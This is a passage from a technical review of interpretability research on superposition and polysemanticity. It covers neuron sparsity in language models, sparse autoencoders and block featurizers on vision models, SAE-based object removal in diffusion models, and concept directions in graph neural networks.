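They then had AI agents describe each neuron and tested what another model could predict from the description. That model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is easy because random text is usually about something else. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. Putting these simulated values into the model repaired part of the damage from removing the neuron, 73% of the most that such a repair could achieve.

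The sparsity result looks weaker in other models. Researchers writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. The share falls with size, but the number of neurons needed rises:

| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
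|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These are all dense models, which run every neuron on every token. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also has a "shared expert" that is always on, which they left untouched. inneratom-ai found that, with the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, or 12% if all of them were selected from one pool. In dense models, an account that covers only the strongest few percent of activations leaves out much of what the model uses, though needing many neurons does not make each one polysemantic.

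Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also look selective for a different reason. A component called the router decides which experts process each token, so an expert may receive only similar tokens. In two such models, the researchers grouped the tokens with k-means clustering instead, and neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's grouping. They have not yet run this check on the model from the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

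### What does a neuron write?

What activates a neuron can be a poor guide to what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore also look at what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B's chat version is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have nothing to do with each other, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". (Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it uses only one pole for this.)

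Shone and Dunlap interpret a neuron's vector using the J-lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the method measures how the final layer responds to small changes in the residual stream at one layer. Averaging these responses over many texts gives a matrix J. For a neuron with vector w, multiplying Jw by the matrix that turns the final layer into word scores shows which words the neuron tends to promote.

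Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Examining what a neuron contributes tests superposition more directly than listing the texts that activate it. A neuron has only one output vector, so if it served two unrelated features, activating it for one would also contribute something related to the other.

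The main limit is that the lens finds only concepts the model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues describe these as a privileged set on top of "a much larger volume of automatic processing". A neuron could write "John" along with some grammatical information that corresponds to no word, and the lens might show only "John".

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as trained methods. A classifier can combine evidence from many neurons, so its advantage doesn't imply that any of them is polysemantic.

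### More facts than neurons

The best theoretical argument that facts share neurons in MLPs is based on how many facts an MLP can store. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, give a formula for building an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts without training. Storing F facts this way takes a number of parameters proportional to F·log F, the best possible rate, and earlier experiments found that trained language models come close to it. One MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has about 176 million weights, which, ignoring constant factors, is enough to store several million facts. It has only 14,336 neurons, so most facts cannot have a neuron to themselves.

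A model doesn't need a separate neuron for each fact if facts correspond to combinations of neurons. There are about 103 million pairs of neurons in that layer, and a model could recall "Austin" when its neurons for "Texas" and "capital" are both active, even if each neuron has only one meaning. The neuron study by Shone and Dunlap supports this. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A high capacity for storing facts is therefore evidence that models spread facts over many neurons, which is a weaker claim than that they superpose unrelated features.

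### The residual stream is still crowded

Superposition and neuron polysemanticity are different things, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Even if every MLP neuron represented only one feature, the residual stream could still overlay features. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons across its 32 layers, all writing into the same 4,096 dimensions, so most of their output vectors have to overlap with others.

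Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained models with little spare capacity compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLPs. The stream needs compression much more, and overlap in both places would cause so much interference that correcting the errors would probably take more capacity than the overlap saved. A neuron that detects a single feature could also use its nonlinearity to ignore small amounts of interference from the stream. Linsefors adds that VPD, a parameter-decomposition method, finds fewer active MLP components than there are neurons, though this count is only as reliable as the decomposition.

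In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study the accidental connections between units that such overlap creates. With hundreds of thousands of units and only a few thousand dimensions, a model cannot set every connection independently, so some will be large even though they do nothing useful. Turner and colleagues still regard neurons as polysemantic, but this problem would remain even if each unit represented only one feature.

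The residual stream can also carry only so much at once. If n neurons wrote equally strong vectors in random directions into d dimensions, the interference when reading one neuron's contribution would be about √(n/d) times the signal. The largest Gemma 3 model has a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions, and if all the 286,000 neurons it needs per token wrote this way, the interference would be about seven times the signal. So the model can't be using them as 286,000 separate signals. Many neurons probably contribute to the same features, or a few write much more strongly than the rest. The number of neurons therefore can't be used to estimate the number of features in the stream.

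The simplest case for superposition in the residual stream uses the model's vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, and each starts as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Picking the nearest entry in the embedding table recovers the token exactly. If each token's identity is a feature, the residual stream holds far more features than dimensions before the first layer. But as with facts, these vectors may combine a much smaller set of properties, such as language, part of speech and topic. Settling this would require evidence of more than 4,096 properties that vary separately and that later layers use.

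Even then, counting directions may not be enough. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task when added at each of four strengths. If each direction corresponded to one feature, adding more of the vector should only strengthen the same effect. Hewitt found the vector by optimization, so it may be unlike anything the model produces on its own. But the result resembles the code h = f₁ + 2f₂ from the first section, in which two features share one direction and can be told apart by the size of h. If trained models do this naturally, a list of feature directions would underestimate how much the residual stream stores.

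## What has been found in vision transformers and image generators?

Like language models, vision transformers have a residual stream, so the axes of most of their activation vectors are arbitrary. Researchers have trained large dictionaries on these models and on image generators, and many of the latents respond to a single visual concept. Recent studies test whether those latents match human labels, whether several models share them, and what happens when researchers edit them.

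### Patches, captions and noise

A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector. It processes these vectors with attention blocks and MLPs, as a language model does with tokens. Many models add a class token, which gathers information about the whole image. Attention can bring in information from anywhere in the image, so a patch's vector may describe much more than the patch itself.

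The vision models below differ mainly in their training. The one called simply ViT learned to classify labelled photographs. CLIP pairs an image network with a text network and learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. SigLIP is a later model of the same kind. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn from images alone. DINOv2 learns to represent different crops of an image consistently and to fill in hidden patches.

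Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Some use a transformer to remove the noise, but the generators in the studies below (Stable Diffusion v1.5, SDXL and SDXL Turbo) use a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its grid of activations and then enlarges it again. The U-Net takes in the prompt through attention layers. SDXL Turbo is a faster version of SDXL that can produce an image in one step.

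### Are latents clearer than neurons?

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP's class token and measured how focused each latent was. Their score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images strongly activate the latent. They computed the similarity with a different model, DINOv2.

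At each of the five places tested, CLIP's best neuron scored only 0.01. The best latents of a BatchTopK SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the SAE had as many latents as CLIP has dimensions, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. Matryoshka SAEs did better at the smallest size, with best scores of 0.82 to 0.86. To check the score, the researchers showed people the top images for two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time, and 94% of the time when the two units' scores were furthest apart.

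The latents are clearly more focused, but the comparison may make the neurons look worse than they are. Most of these "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, and Arora and colleagues found that a similarly arbitrary choice of axes had exaggerated SAEs' advantage in language models. The score also rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If a coordinate takes both positive and negative values, a typical image lands near the middle, and almost every pair of unrelated images counts toward the average. The coordinate would then score badly even if the images that activate it most all showed parrots.

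The improvement over neurons also does not depend on having more latents than dimensions. In the smallest Matryoshka SAE, about 90% of latents scored better than the neurons. Scores across the whole dictionary improved as its size increased to four times the width of the layer, then fell. K-means showed a similar pattern in ResNet50, where adding directions beyond half the number of channels did not help.

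Pach and colleagues also edited latents and measured the effect on LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They set one latent to a fixed value in every image token, decoded the result and passed it to the language model. When they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a love poem, raising a "pencil" latent made it write about pencils. Setting a "knife" latent to negative values made it leave the knives out of its description of a photograph, though it still mentioned the strawberries beside them.

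In a larger test, they asked LLaVA for a one-word description and compared the word with the images that most activate the edited latent. On a white image, editing raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Mismatched pictures and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs 0.283, so the edit closed about two-thirds of the gap between the unedited score and the correct-pair score. LLaVA therefore responds to many of these directions. But real images do not produce the same strong "pencil" signal in every patch, so the experiment doesn't show that CLIP normally adds its pencil feature along exactly that direction.

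### Why the evaluations disagree

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) describes one of the largest vision dictionaries, with more than 32,000 latents for DINOv2, and finds that different tasks use different latents. Latents for borders are central to dividing an image into regions, while depth estimation draws on latents for three families of depth cues. These links between latents and tasks are better evidence than attractive example images.

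Human labels can also be used to check what latents represent. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches latents from CLIP and DINOv2 to labelled attributes, allowing several latents per attribute. It then tests the matches on pairs of images created to differ in one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from plain to striped. If the matches are right, the latents for "striped" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off.

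Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to the edited images. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that correlates with a label by chance, so even an untrained SAE scores better as it grows. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained SAE's score and recommend moderate dictionary sizes.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs trained on individual patches from DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. One model captioned parts of each image, and a language model used the captions to guess what a latent responds to. The language model then predicted the latent's activations on other images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. The ranges below cover three vision models and three image collections.

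| Type of SAE | Latents active per patch | Variance explained | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 50% | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee latents that are easy to describe. The basic SAEs used half of their latents on every patch, so they were hardly sparse, and their low scores are weak evidence against sparse dictionaries in general. The matching-pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time to reconstruct what remains of the activation, were far sparser and scored best on average. Captions also lose visual detail, so some low scores may be due to the captions rather than the latents.

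The score from Pach's group ranked the matching-pursuit SAEs last in all nine combinations of model and image collection, whereas the prediction test ranked them first in six. The published formula may be partly responsible, because it divides by the number of image pairs, which gives any rarely active latent a low score even if all its images look alike. Sparse latents can score near 1 only if the formula divides by the total weight instead.

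Training an SAE on separate patches can also break one concept into several latents, each with holes in the region it should cover. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* points out that shuffling an image's patches leaves the usual SAE loss unchanged, so nothing in the loss encourages neighbouring patches of, say, grass to use the same latent. The paper proposes splitting each patch's code into a part that should resemble its neighbours' codes and a part for local detail.

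This spatial SAE recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings, though the artificial data had the same two-part structure as the method. On DINOv2, its latents also matched concepts better, but it reconstructed fine detail less well. If ordinary SAEs break up concepts this way, counting their latents overestimates the number of features.

### One dictionary for several models

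If different networks represent the same properties, one set of latents might describe them all. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a shared dictionary of 6,144 latents on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same latents.

At each training step, the researchers pick one model at random and encode its activations h⁽ⁱ⁾ into a sparse code z. All three decoders then try to reconstruct their own model's activations for the same images from that code. The loss is

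‖h⁽¹⁾ − D⁽¹⁾z‖ + ‖h⁽²⁾ − D⁽²⁾z‖ + ‖h⁽³⁾ − D⁽³⁾z‖.

A code computed from SigLIP's activations must therefore also predict the activations of DINOv2 and ViT on the same image. These predictions explained some of the variance for every pair of models, though each model's code reconstructed that model's own activations best.

Thasarathan and colleagues compared how often each latent was active in three models to find out which latents the models share. Their measure is 1 if a latent is active equally often in all three and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 latents scored at or near 1. Another group clustered around 0.6, close to the 0.63 that a latent would score if two models used it equally and the third never did.

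The researchers also counted how often all three models activated a latent on the same patch, because models can activate a latent equally often but on different images. They then compared the shared dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately, treating two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5.

| Model | Activations that coincide in all three models | Shared latents that match one from the model's own SAE |
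|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 27% | 26% |
| SigLIP | 34% | 23% |
| ViT | 33% | 38% |

About 100 of the most important latents coincided 50–80% of the time, and more important latents coincided more often. Some latents appeared only in DINOv2, including ones for converging perspective lines, tilted views and the corners of boxes. These fit its training, which rewards consistency across views of a scene.

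A shared latent shows that the activations of one model help predict those of another, but not that both models represent the same feature. For example, if cows usually stand on grass, a single latent could decode to "grass" in one model and "cow" in another and still reduce the loss. Something like this may have happened with a latent for brown grass. When the researchers generated images to activate it as strongly as possible, the images for some models included birds.

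The low overlap with separate SAEs may mean that joint training finds real features that separate training misses, as Thasarathan and colleagues suggest, or that it creates compromise features that don't exactly fit any one model. Separate SAEs can also disagree with each other when trained on the same model. Intervening on a shared latent in each of the three models would be a better test.

### Blocks of directions

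An ordinary SAE gives each latent one direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, instead use blocks of several directions. A block with three directions contributes

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃

to the activation vector, and its strength is √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²). The method, a block-sparse featurizer, keeps only the strongest blocks but lets the coefficients inside each block take any values, including negative ones. The strength shows how much of a concept is present, and the mix of coefficients shows which version of it. A block for rabbit faces, for example, responds to the eyes and the nose with different mixes. Rotating the three directions within their subspace changes neither the strength nor the contribution, so the individual directions have no meaning of their own.

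The researchers built three versions. The Grassmannian version keeps the directions in a block at right angles to each other and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. A second version learns the encoder and the dictionary separately. The third, called group lasso, shrinks every block towards zero instead of keeping a fixed number of blocks.

On artificial data made by adding together points from circles, spheres and other shapes, the three versions recovered individual shapes with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, close to the best possible 0.99. A TopK SAE reached only 0.53 because it split each shape among several latents. The data exactly matched the assumptions behind blocks, so this test doesn't show whether real networks match them too.

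Fel and colleagues compared description lengths instead of reconstruction errors, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. The description length is the number of bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a given accuracy. It includes the bits that encode which blocks are active, their coefficients and the remaining error, plus a share of the bits that encode the dictionary.

Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits needed to identify which ones are active. Suppose a code uses 8 of 4,096 blocks, each with three directions. There are about 2⁸¹ ways to choose the blocks, so identifying them takes about 81 bits. With the same 12,288 directions and no blocks, identifying 24 separate latents would take about 247 bits. Both codes also transmit 24 coefficients. Blocks are worthwhile only if the directions in each one tend to be active together, because otherwise the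 code wastes bits on coefficients it doesn't need.

For the final layer of DINOv3, the researchers allowed an error of 20% of the variance because that much error barely reduced classification and segmentation performance. The Grassmannian version needed fewer bits with blocks than with single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried, and its best block size was between two and four. The version with a separate encoder did best with one to three directions per block, so in some settings single directions were as good as any larger block. Block sizes near the best one needed similar numbers of bits. The single-direction dictionaries came from the same methods with a block size of one, not from separately designed SAEs.

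The researchers conclude that DINOv3's concepts have about three dimensions on average, but this figure depends on the measure. They used the stable rank, which gives most weight to the largest directions of variation and stayed between two and four even when blocks had 16 directions. The effective rank, which gives more weight to small variations, is about ten for the same block size in two of the three versions.

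Blocks also change the threshold for superposition. The DINOv3 layer has 768 dimensions, so it can hold 256 three-dimensional blocks at right angles to one another. The featurizers had 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, but the researchers chose those numbers. To establish superposition, they would need to show that more than 256 such blocks are real and vary separately.

### Curves and sunlight

The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are a familiar test case. Single-direction dictionaries split the curves into many latents, each covering a narrow range of orientations. One Grassmannian block with 16 directions was active at every orientation, and its contribution traced a closed loop as the curve rotated through 360°.

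A loop of this kind is a sum of waves in the orientation θ, the first using cos θ and sin θ, the second cos 2θ and sin 2θ, and so on. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variation. The second wave repeats every half turn, which may explain why some curve neurons respond equally to curves facing opposite ways.

The shorter waves might have been an artifact of the method, so Fel and colleagues passed an artificial signal containing only the first wave through the same block. The output contained none of the others. When they added random noise of matched strength, the second and third waves each held only 0.04% of the variation. The waves are therefore part of the network's response to curves. Each wave needs a plane, so the first three occupy six dimensions. A simple circle would need only two, while giving each orientation its own feature would take far more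 than six features.

To find blocks in DINOv3 that track lighting, the researchers rendered twelve 3D objects while moving the sun around them, then ranked blocks by how closely each followed the changes. One block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another the amount of shadow, whatever the object was. Because the sun's position was known, this is a stronger test than comparing similar-looking photographs. But with thousands of blocks to choose from, the best matches could be partly due to chance. Testing the chosen blocks on newly rendered objects would show how much.

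Blocks also did better on ordinary photographs. For each ImageNet class, the researchers picked the block or single-direction latent that best detected it, and blocks were more accurate at every sparsity tested. Blocks also gave smoother maps of where each concept was active, by a factor of about five with four directions per block and 64 active blocks. Neighbouring patches of an object can look different and still use the same block.

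Fel and colleagues trained a featurizer on SDXL to test whether blocks affect a network's output. They prompted SDXL for a pretzel, held the pretzel block at a chosen value for four denoising steps and compared the resulting images. They chose values that the block had taken in real activations, so the edit stayed within the block's usual range.

They also fitted a grid to the activations of blocks for hats, men and coffee, and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring points usually gave similar images, although the grid's axes had no clear meaning. These example images show that the position within a block affects the picture, but not how often such edits work or how much better they are than edits with an SAE.

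### Finding an object and removing it

*SAeUron* (2025), a method by Cywiński and Deja, uses SAE latents to stop generators from producing certain objects. It first finds latents that account for a larger share of the SAE's activity when an object is present than when it is absent. While the generator is running, the method multiplies these latents by a negative number wherever they are unusually active. For rabbits, descriptions written by GPT-4o suggest that the chosen latents respond to faces, eyes and ears.

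In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested four similar sparse autoencoder (SAE) methods: SAeUron, SAEmnesia, G-SAE and an SAE that Surkov and colleagues had developed to edit images in SDXL Turbo. The first three ran on Stable Diffusion v1.5. SAEmnesia and G-SAE use labels during training to tie concepts to particular latents.

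The latents located objects well, especially in the later denoising steps, when the picture had become clear, but using them to remove the objects often spoiled the image. If a "horse" latent has an activation of 2, setting it to zero would remove its contribution, but multiplying it by −5 gives −10, a value the generator has never processed. At typical strengths, the edits pushed between 19% and 84% of activation values outside their normal range, depending on the method.

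A vision-language model then checked the images for visible faults such as grey blobs. It detected them in 2% of images from unmodified Stable Diffusion and 1% from SDXL Turbo, but in 43.1% to 61% after the edits. In a smaller check, 18 people found faults in 91% of SAEmnesia's images, while the model detected them in 40%, so the automatic figures may be too low.

Cassano and colleagues then used the same latents only as detectors. Wherever the latents indicated the object, they replaced the activation vectors at that position and its neighbours with vectors the generator had produced elsewhere in the same image. The table shows how often each approach left visible faults and how often a classifier no longer recognized the object.

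| Method | Faults, multiplying latents | Faults, replacing patches | Object removed, multiplying latents | Object removed, replacing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SAE on SDXL Turbo | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

For the first three methods, replacing patches gave much cleaner images and removed the object about as often or more often. The low fault rate on SDXL Turbo is less impressive because the object was still recognizable in about 86% of images. Results also varied by object: with SAeUron's latents, the fault rate fell from 98% to 4% when removing birds, but only from 57% to 53% when removing dogs.

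When the researchers replaced only the positions that SAeUron's latents had marked, the object disappeared in 49% of cases, compared with 85% when they also replaced the neighbouring positions. The neighbouring positions evidently held enough information for the generator to draw the object anyway. Deliberately chosen additions to the prompt also brought many objects back, reducing the removal rate for SAeUron with patch replacement from 85% to 28%.

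A large enough negative value would take activations out of range along any direction, so the faults do not prove that the latents have the wrong directions. But if the chosen latents carried all the generator's information about an object, setting them to zero should remove it, and weaker edits often left it in the picture. Replacing patches doesn't test the directions, because it needs only a map of where the object is, which any accurate classifier could provide.

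## What has been found in graph neural networks?

Graph neural networks work on nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) is the first systematic study of the subject. The researchers found that the directions for different concepts often overlap heavily, even in a layer with four times as many dimensions as concepts. A shortage of dimensions can't explain that overlap, so it must come from the way these networks mix information or the way the researchers measured the directions.

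### Message passing and pooling

A graph neural network gives each node an activation vector, initially based on input data such as atom type. Each message-passing layer updates a node's vector by combining it with those of the node's neighbours, using learned weights. After three layers, a node's vector can depend on nodes up to three edges away.

Three common designs differ in how they combine neighbouring nodes' vectors. A graph convolutional network (GCN) adds them with weights that depend only on how many neighbours each node has, which smooths out differences between nearby nodes. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds them without weights and then applies a small feedforward network. A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

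To classify a whole graph, the network pools all the node vectors into one by taking the sum, mean or maximum of each channel. A final layer then predicts the class from the pooled vector. Concepts can therefore exist at the node level ("this atom is in a ring") or at the graph level ("this molecule contains a ring").

### Neurons that match graph concepts

Early work looked at single neurons. *Convolutional Networks on Graphs for Learning Molecular Fingerprints* (2015) shows the molecular fragments that most activate individual neurons. The neuron that best predicted solubility responded most strongly to fragments with an OH group, a standard sign of solubility.

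In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) searched for a logical description of each neuron, built from simple statements about a node and its neighbours. One neuron responded to atoms that were neither fluorine nor chlorine and had exactly one carbon neighbour. In networks that predict whether a molecule causes mutations, they found neurons that responded to carbon rings and to NO₂ groups, a known cause of mutations.

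At least three neurons in that network detected NO₂ groups. This redundancy is the opposite of what a shortage of neurons would produce. But the method can hide polysemantic neurons because its descriptions may contain "or", so a neuron that responds to two unrelated groups can still get a high score. The neurons with the most influence on the output scored only about 0.5 out of 1, so their descriptions left out much of their activity.

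Longer training lowered the scores, sometimes without improving accuracy. Neurons may have taken on more features, or their features may have become harder to describe with the available statements.

### Two datasets with known concepts

Pertl's group built two artificial datasets so that they would know which concepts a network needs. In the first, each graph is a chain of 20 nodes. Each node has a 10% chance of having no type and otherwise has one of 16 types. For each type, the network must predict whether two neighbouring nodes share it.

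Graphs in the second dataset contain cycles of three, four, five or six nodes, joined by short paths. A graph gets label A if it has both a triangle and a hexagon, and label B if it has both a square and a pentagon. Each node's only input is its number of neighbours, so the network has to detect the cycles from the connections.

For the chains, the researchers estimated directions by averaging the pooled vectors of graphs with a given label and by training linear probes for node-level concepts. For the cycles, they used probes at both the node and graph levels. They kept a class if the network recognized at least half of its examples, and a probe if its AUC was at least 0.6. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

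### Counting axes and measuring overlap

The first measure estimates how many perpendicular axes a set of directions really uses. The directions form the rows of a matrix with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which show how much of the set lies along each axis. With pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, the effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

If three singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 3, and it is lower if those three are unequal. The superposition index is the number of features divided by the effective rank, or features per effective axis.

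The second measure, Welch-normalized overlap, compares the average squared cosine between pairs of directions with two benchmarks. For k random directions in r dimensions, the average is 1/r. The lowest possible average is (k − r)/(r(k − 1)), or zero if k is at most r. This is the packing bound from the toy models, divided by the number of pairs. The overlap score is

(average − lowest)/(1/r − lowest),

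so 0 is the best possible packing, 1 is random and higher values are worse than random. Pertl and colleagues set r to the effective rank, rounded up, and first project the directions onto their r main axes.

Three directions are enough to show how the measures differ:

| Arrangement | Effective rank | Superposition index | Average squared cosine | Welch-normalized overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all at right angles | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
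| 120° apart in a plane | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| two identical, one at right angles | 1.97 | 1.52 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| at 0°, 10° and 20° in a plane | 1.46 | 2.06 | 0.94 | 2.76 |

The second and third arrangements have almost the same index, even though one of them has only two distinct directions, but their overlap scores differ.

Neither measure accounts for the layer's width. The last arrangement would get the same scores in a layer with 100 dimensions, 98 of them unused. High scores therefore show that directions are crowded together, but not that the network ran out of dimensions. When computing the index for class means, the researchers first subtract the average of all the class means. This removes one dimension, so for 16 classes the index can't fall below 16/15.

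### What happens as the layer gets wider?

Pertl and colleagues trained networks on the chains with last layers of different widths, each from 16 random starts. Both measures fell at first, rose near a width of 16, the number of types, and then fell again. All three designs showed this pattern, though the peaks were usually smaller for GAT and the curves smoother for GCN.

Their explanation is that extra width has two effects. It lets the network spread out the directions it already has, which reduces overlap, and it lets the network learn more concepts, which adds directions. Near width 16, the second effect outweighs the first. The peak usually came when the number of learned concepts stopped growing, which supports this account. Because the network learns more concepts as width grows, the measures cover different sets of concepts at different widths, so part of the bump may come from weak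 concepts that only just passed the threshold.

In wide layers, the graph-level directions came close to the best possible packing, while node-level directions often stayed at the random level or worse. One possible reason is that the task's node-level concepts come in pairs, one pair for each node type, such as "this node has type 3" and "a neighbour has type 3". A GCN that adds a node's own vector to its neighbours' applies the same weights to both, so the two concepts in a pair enter along the same direction. This helps with the task, because two neighbouring nodes of type 3 then produce a larger value than one alone.

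### Four cycles in sixteen dimensions

The cycle networks had three layers of width 16, so each of the four cycle concepts could easily have had its own direction. The researchers trained each design from 250 random starts and recorded how often two probe directions had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9. Roughly one in a million pairs of random directions in 16 dimensions would exceed that threshold.

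| Network and pooling | Node level, at least one pair | Node level, all pairs | Graph level, at least one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, mean | 87.8% | 15.1% | 44.9% |
| GCN, max | 78.8% | 6.7% | 20.2% |
| GIN, mean | 44.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| GIN, max | 41.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| GAT, mean | 64.1% | 2.4% | 10.0% |
| GAT, max | 63.0% | 0.7% | 12.2% |

The closest pairs of directions were usually triangle with square and pentagon with hexagon. In some runs all four directions nearly coincided, as if the network had a single feature for being in a cycle.

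The order of the designs fits how they mix vectors. GCN smooths the most and has the most aligned directions. GIN has the fewest at node level, and it applies a feedforward network after each sum, which can separate the signals again.

Pertl and colleagues conclude that max pooling reduces the sharing of channels between concepts. If a triangle contributes 1 to a channel and a hexagon contributes 2, sum pooling gives 3 when both are present and 2 when only the hexagon is. Max pooling gives 2 in both cases, which makes separate channels more useful.

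The table clearly supports this conclusion only for GCN. Each figure comes from 250 runs or fewer, so the falls of one to three percentage points in the share of runs with an aligned pair for GIN and GAT could easily be chance. At graph level, max pooling increased the share for both architectures, and GIN's rise from 1.1% to 9.2% is too large to dismiss as chance.

### Why do the cycle directions align?

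Pertl's group explains the alignment by the paths along which information travels. If we ignore the nonlinearities, a three-layer network computes

XΘ₀ + ÃXΘ₁ + Ã²XΘ₂ + Ã³XΘ₃,

where X contains the node inputs, Ã is a normalized table of connections and the Θs are learned weights. Ã² describes walks of two steps, Ã³ walks of three. Some of these are closed walks, which return to the node where they started. Detectors for cycles of similar length have to reuse many of the same short walks, so their directions come out similar.

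The way the dataset is built makes the problem worse. Message passing can't determine the length of an isolated cycle if its only input is each node's number of neighbours, because every node has two and ends up with the same vector. In this dataset, one node of each cycle also connects to the rest of the graph, and the network can use the distance to this junction. From a node next to the junction, the long way round to it is four steps in a pentagon and five in a hexagon. Three layers only reach three steps, so if their surroundings match, the pentagon node and the hexagon node have identical vectors, and no probe could distinguish them, however wide the layer.

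Correlated features also get similar directions in toy models. Here, the evidence for the two concepts coincides, but the concepts themselves do not tend to occur together. No node is in both a triangle and a square, and graphs with triangles contain squares less often than chance would predict (the design of the dataset implies a correlation of −0.33).

So the aligned probes may represent only one feature. A direction could separate nodes in triangles or squares from all other nodes without distinguishing triangles from squares. If a fifth of the nodes outside triangles are in squares, this direction has an AUC of 0.9 as a triangle probe, far above the threshold of 0.6. A square probe could pass in the same way. The superposition index would then count one feature as two.

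However, many runs with high overlap classified the graphs accurately, so their node vectors must have held some information that distinguishes the cycles. Pertl and colleagues suggest that the pooled layers use smaller differences in direction or size. If so, the probes miss part of how the network represents cycles, and the probe directions are a poor guide to the directions along which the network adds features.

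The graph-level probes have a similar problem. In GIN with mean pooling, the triangle and hexagon directions were aligned. Half of all graphs contain both shapes, so a probe for either one can partly rely on the network's feature for label A. That would align the probes even if the network stored triangles and hexagons separately. This can't fully explain the probe directions, though, because squares and pentagons occur together just as often, and their directions pointed opposite ways. The researchers think this opposition helps the network reject graphs that have only one of those two shapes.

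### Why pooling favours the axes

Mean pooling has no preferred axes, because rotating all the node vectors and then averaging them gives the same result as averaging first and then rotating. Max pooling takes the maximum of each channel separately, so the choice of axes matters.

Taking the maximum across nodes can erase a feature when features don't have their own channels, as with the rotated features from the first section. Suppose one node has feature 1 and another has feature 2. If each feature has its own channel, the node vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their channel-by-channel maximum is (1, 1), which shows both features. After a 45° rotation, the vectors are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Their maximum is (0.71, 0.71), the same as for feature 1 alone, so feature 2 is lost.

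Pertl and colleagues tested this with a family of pooling functions between the mean and the maximum. For non-negative values x₁ to xₙ, the pooled value is

((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p),

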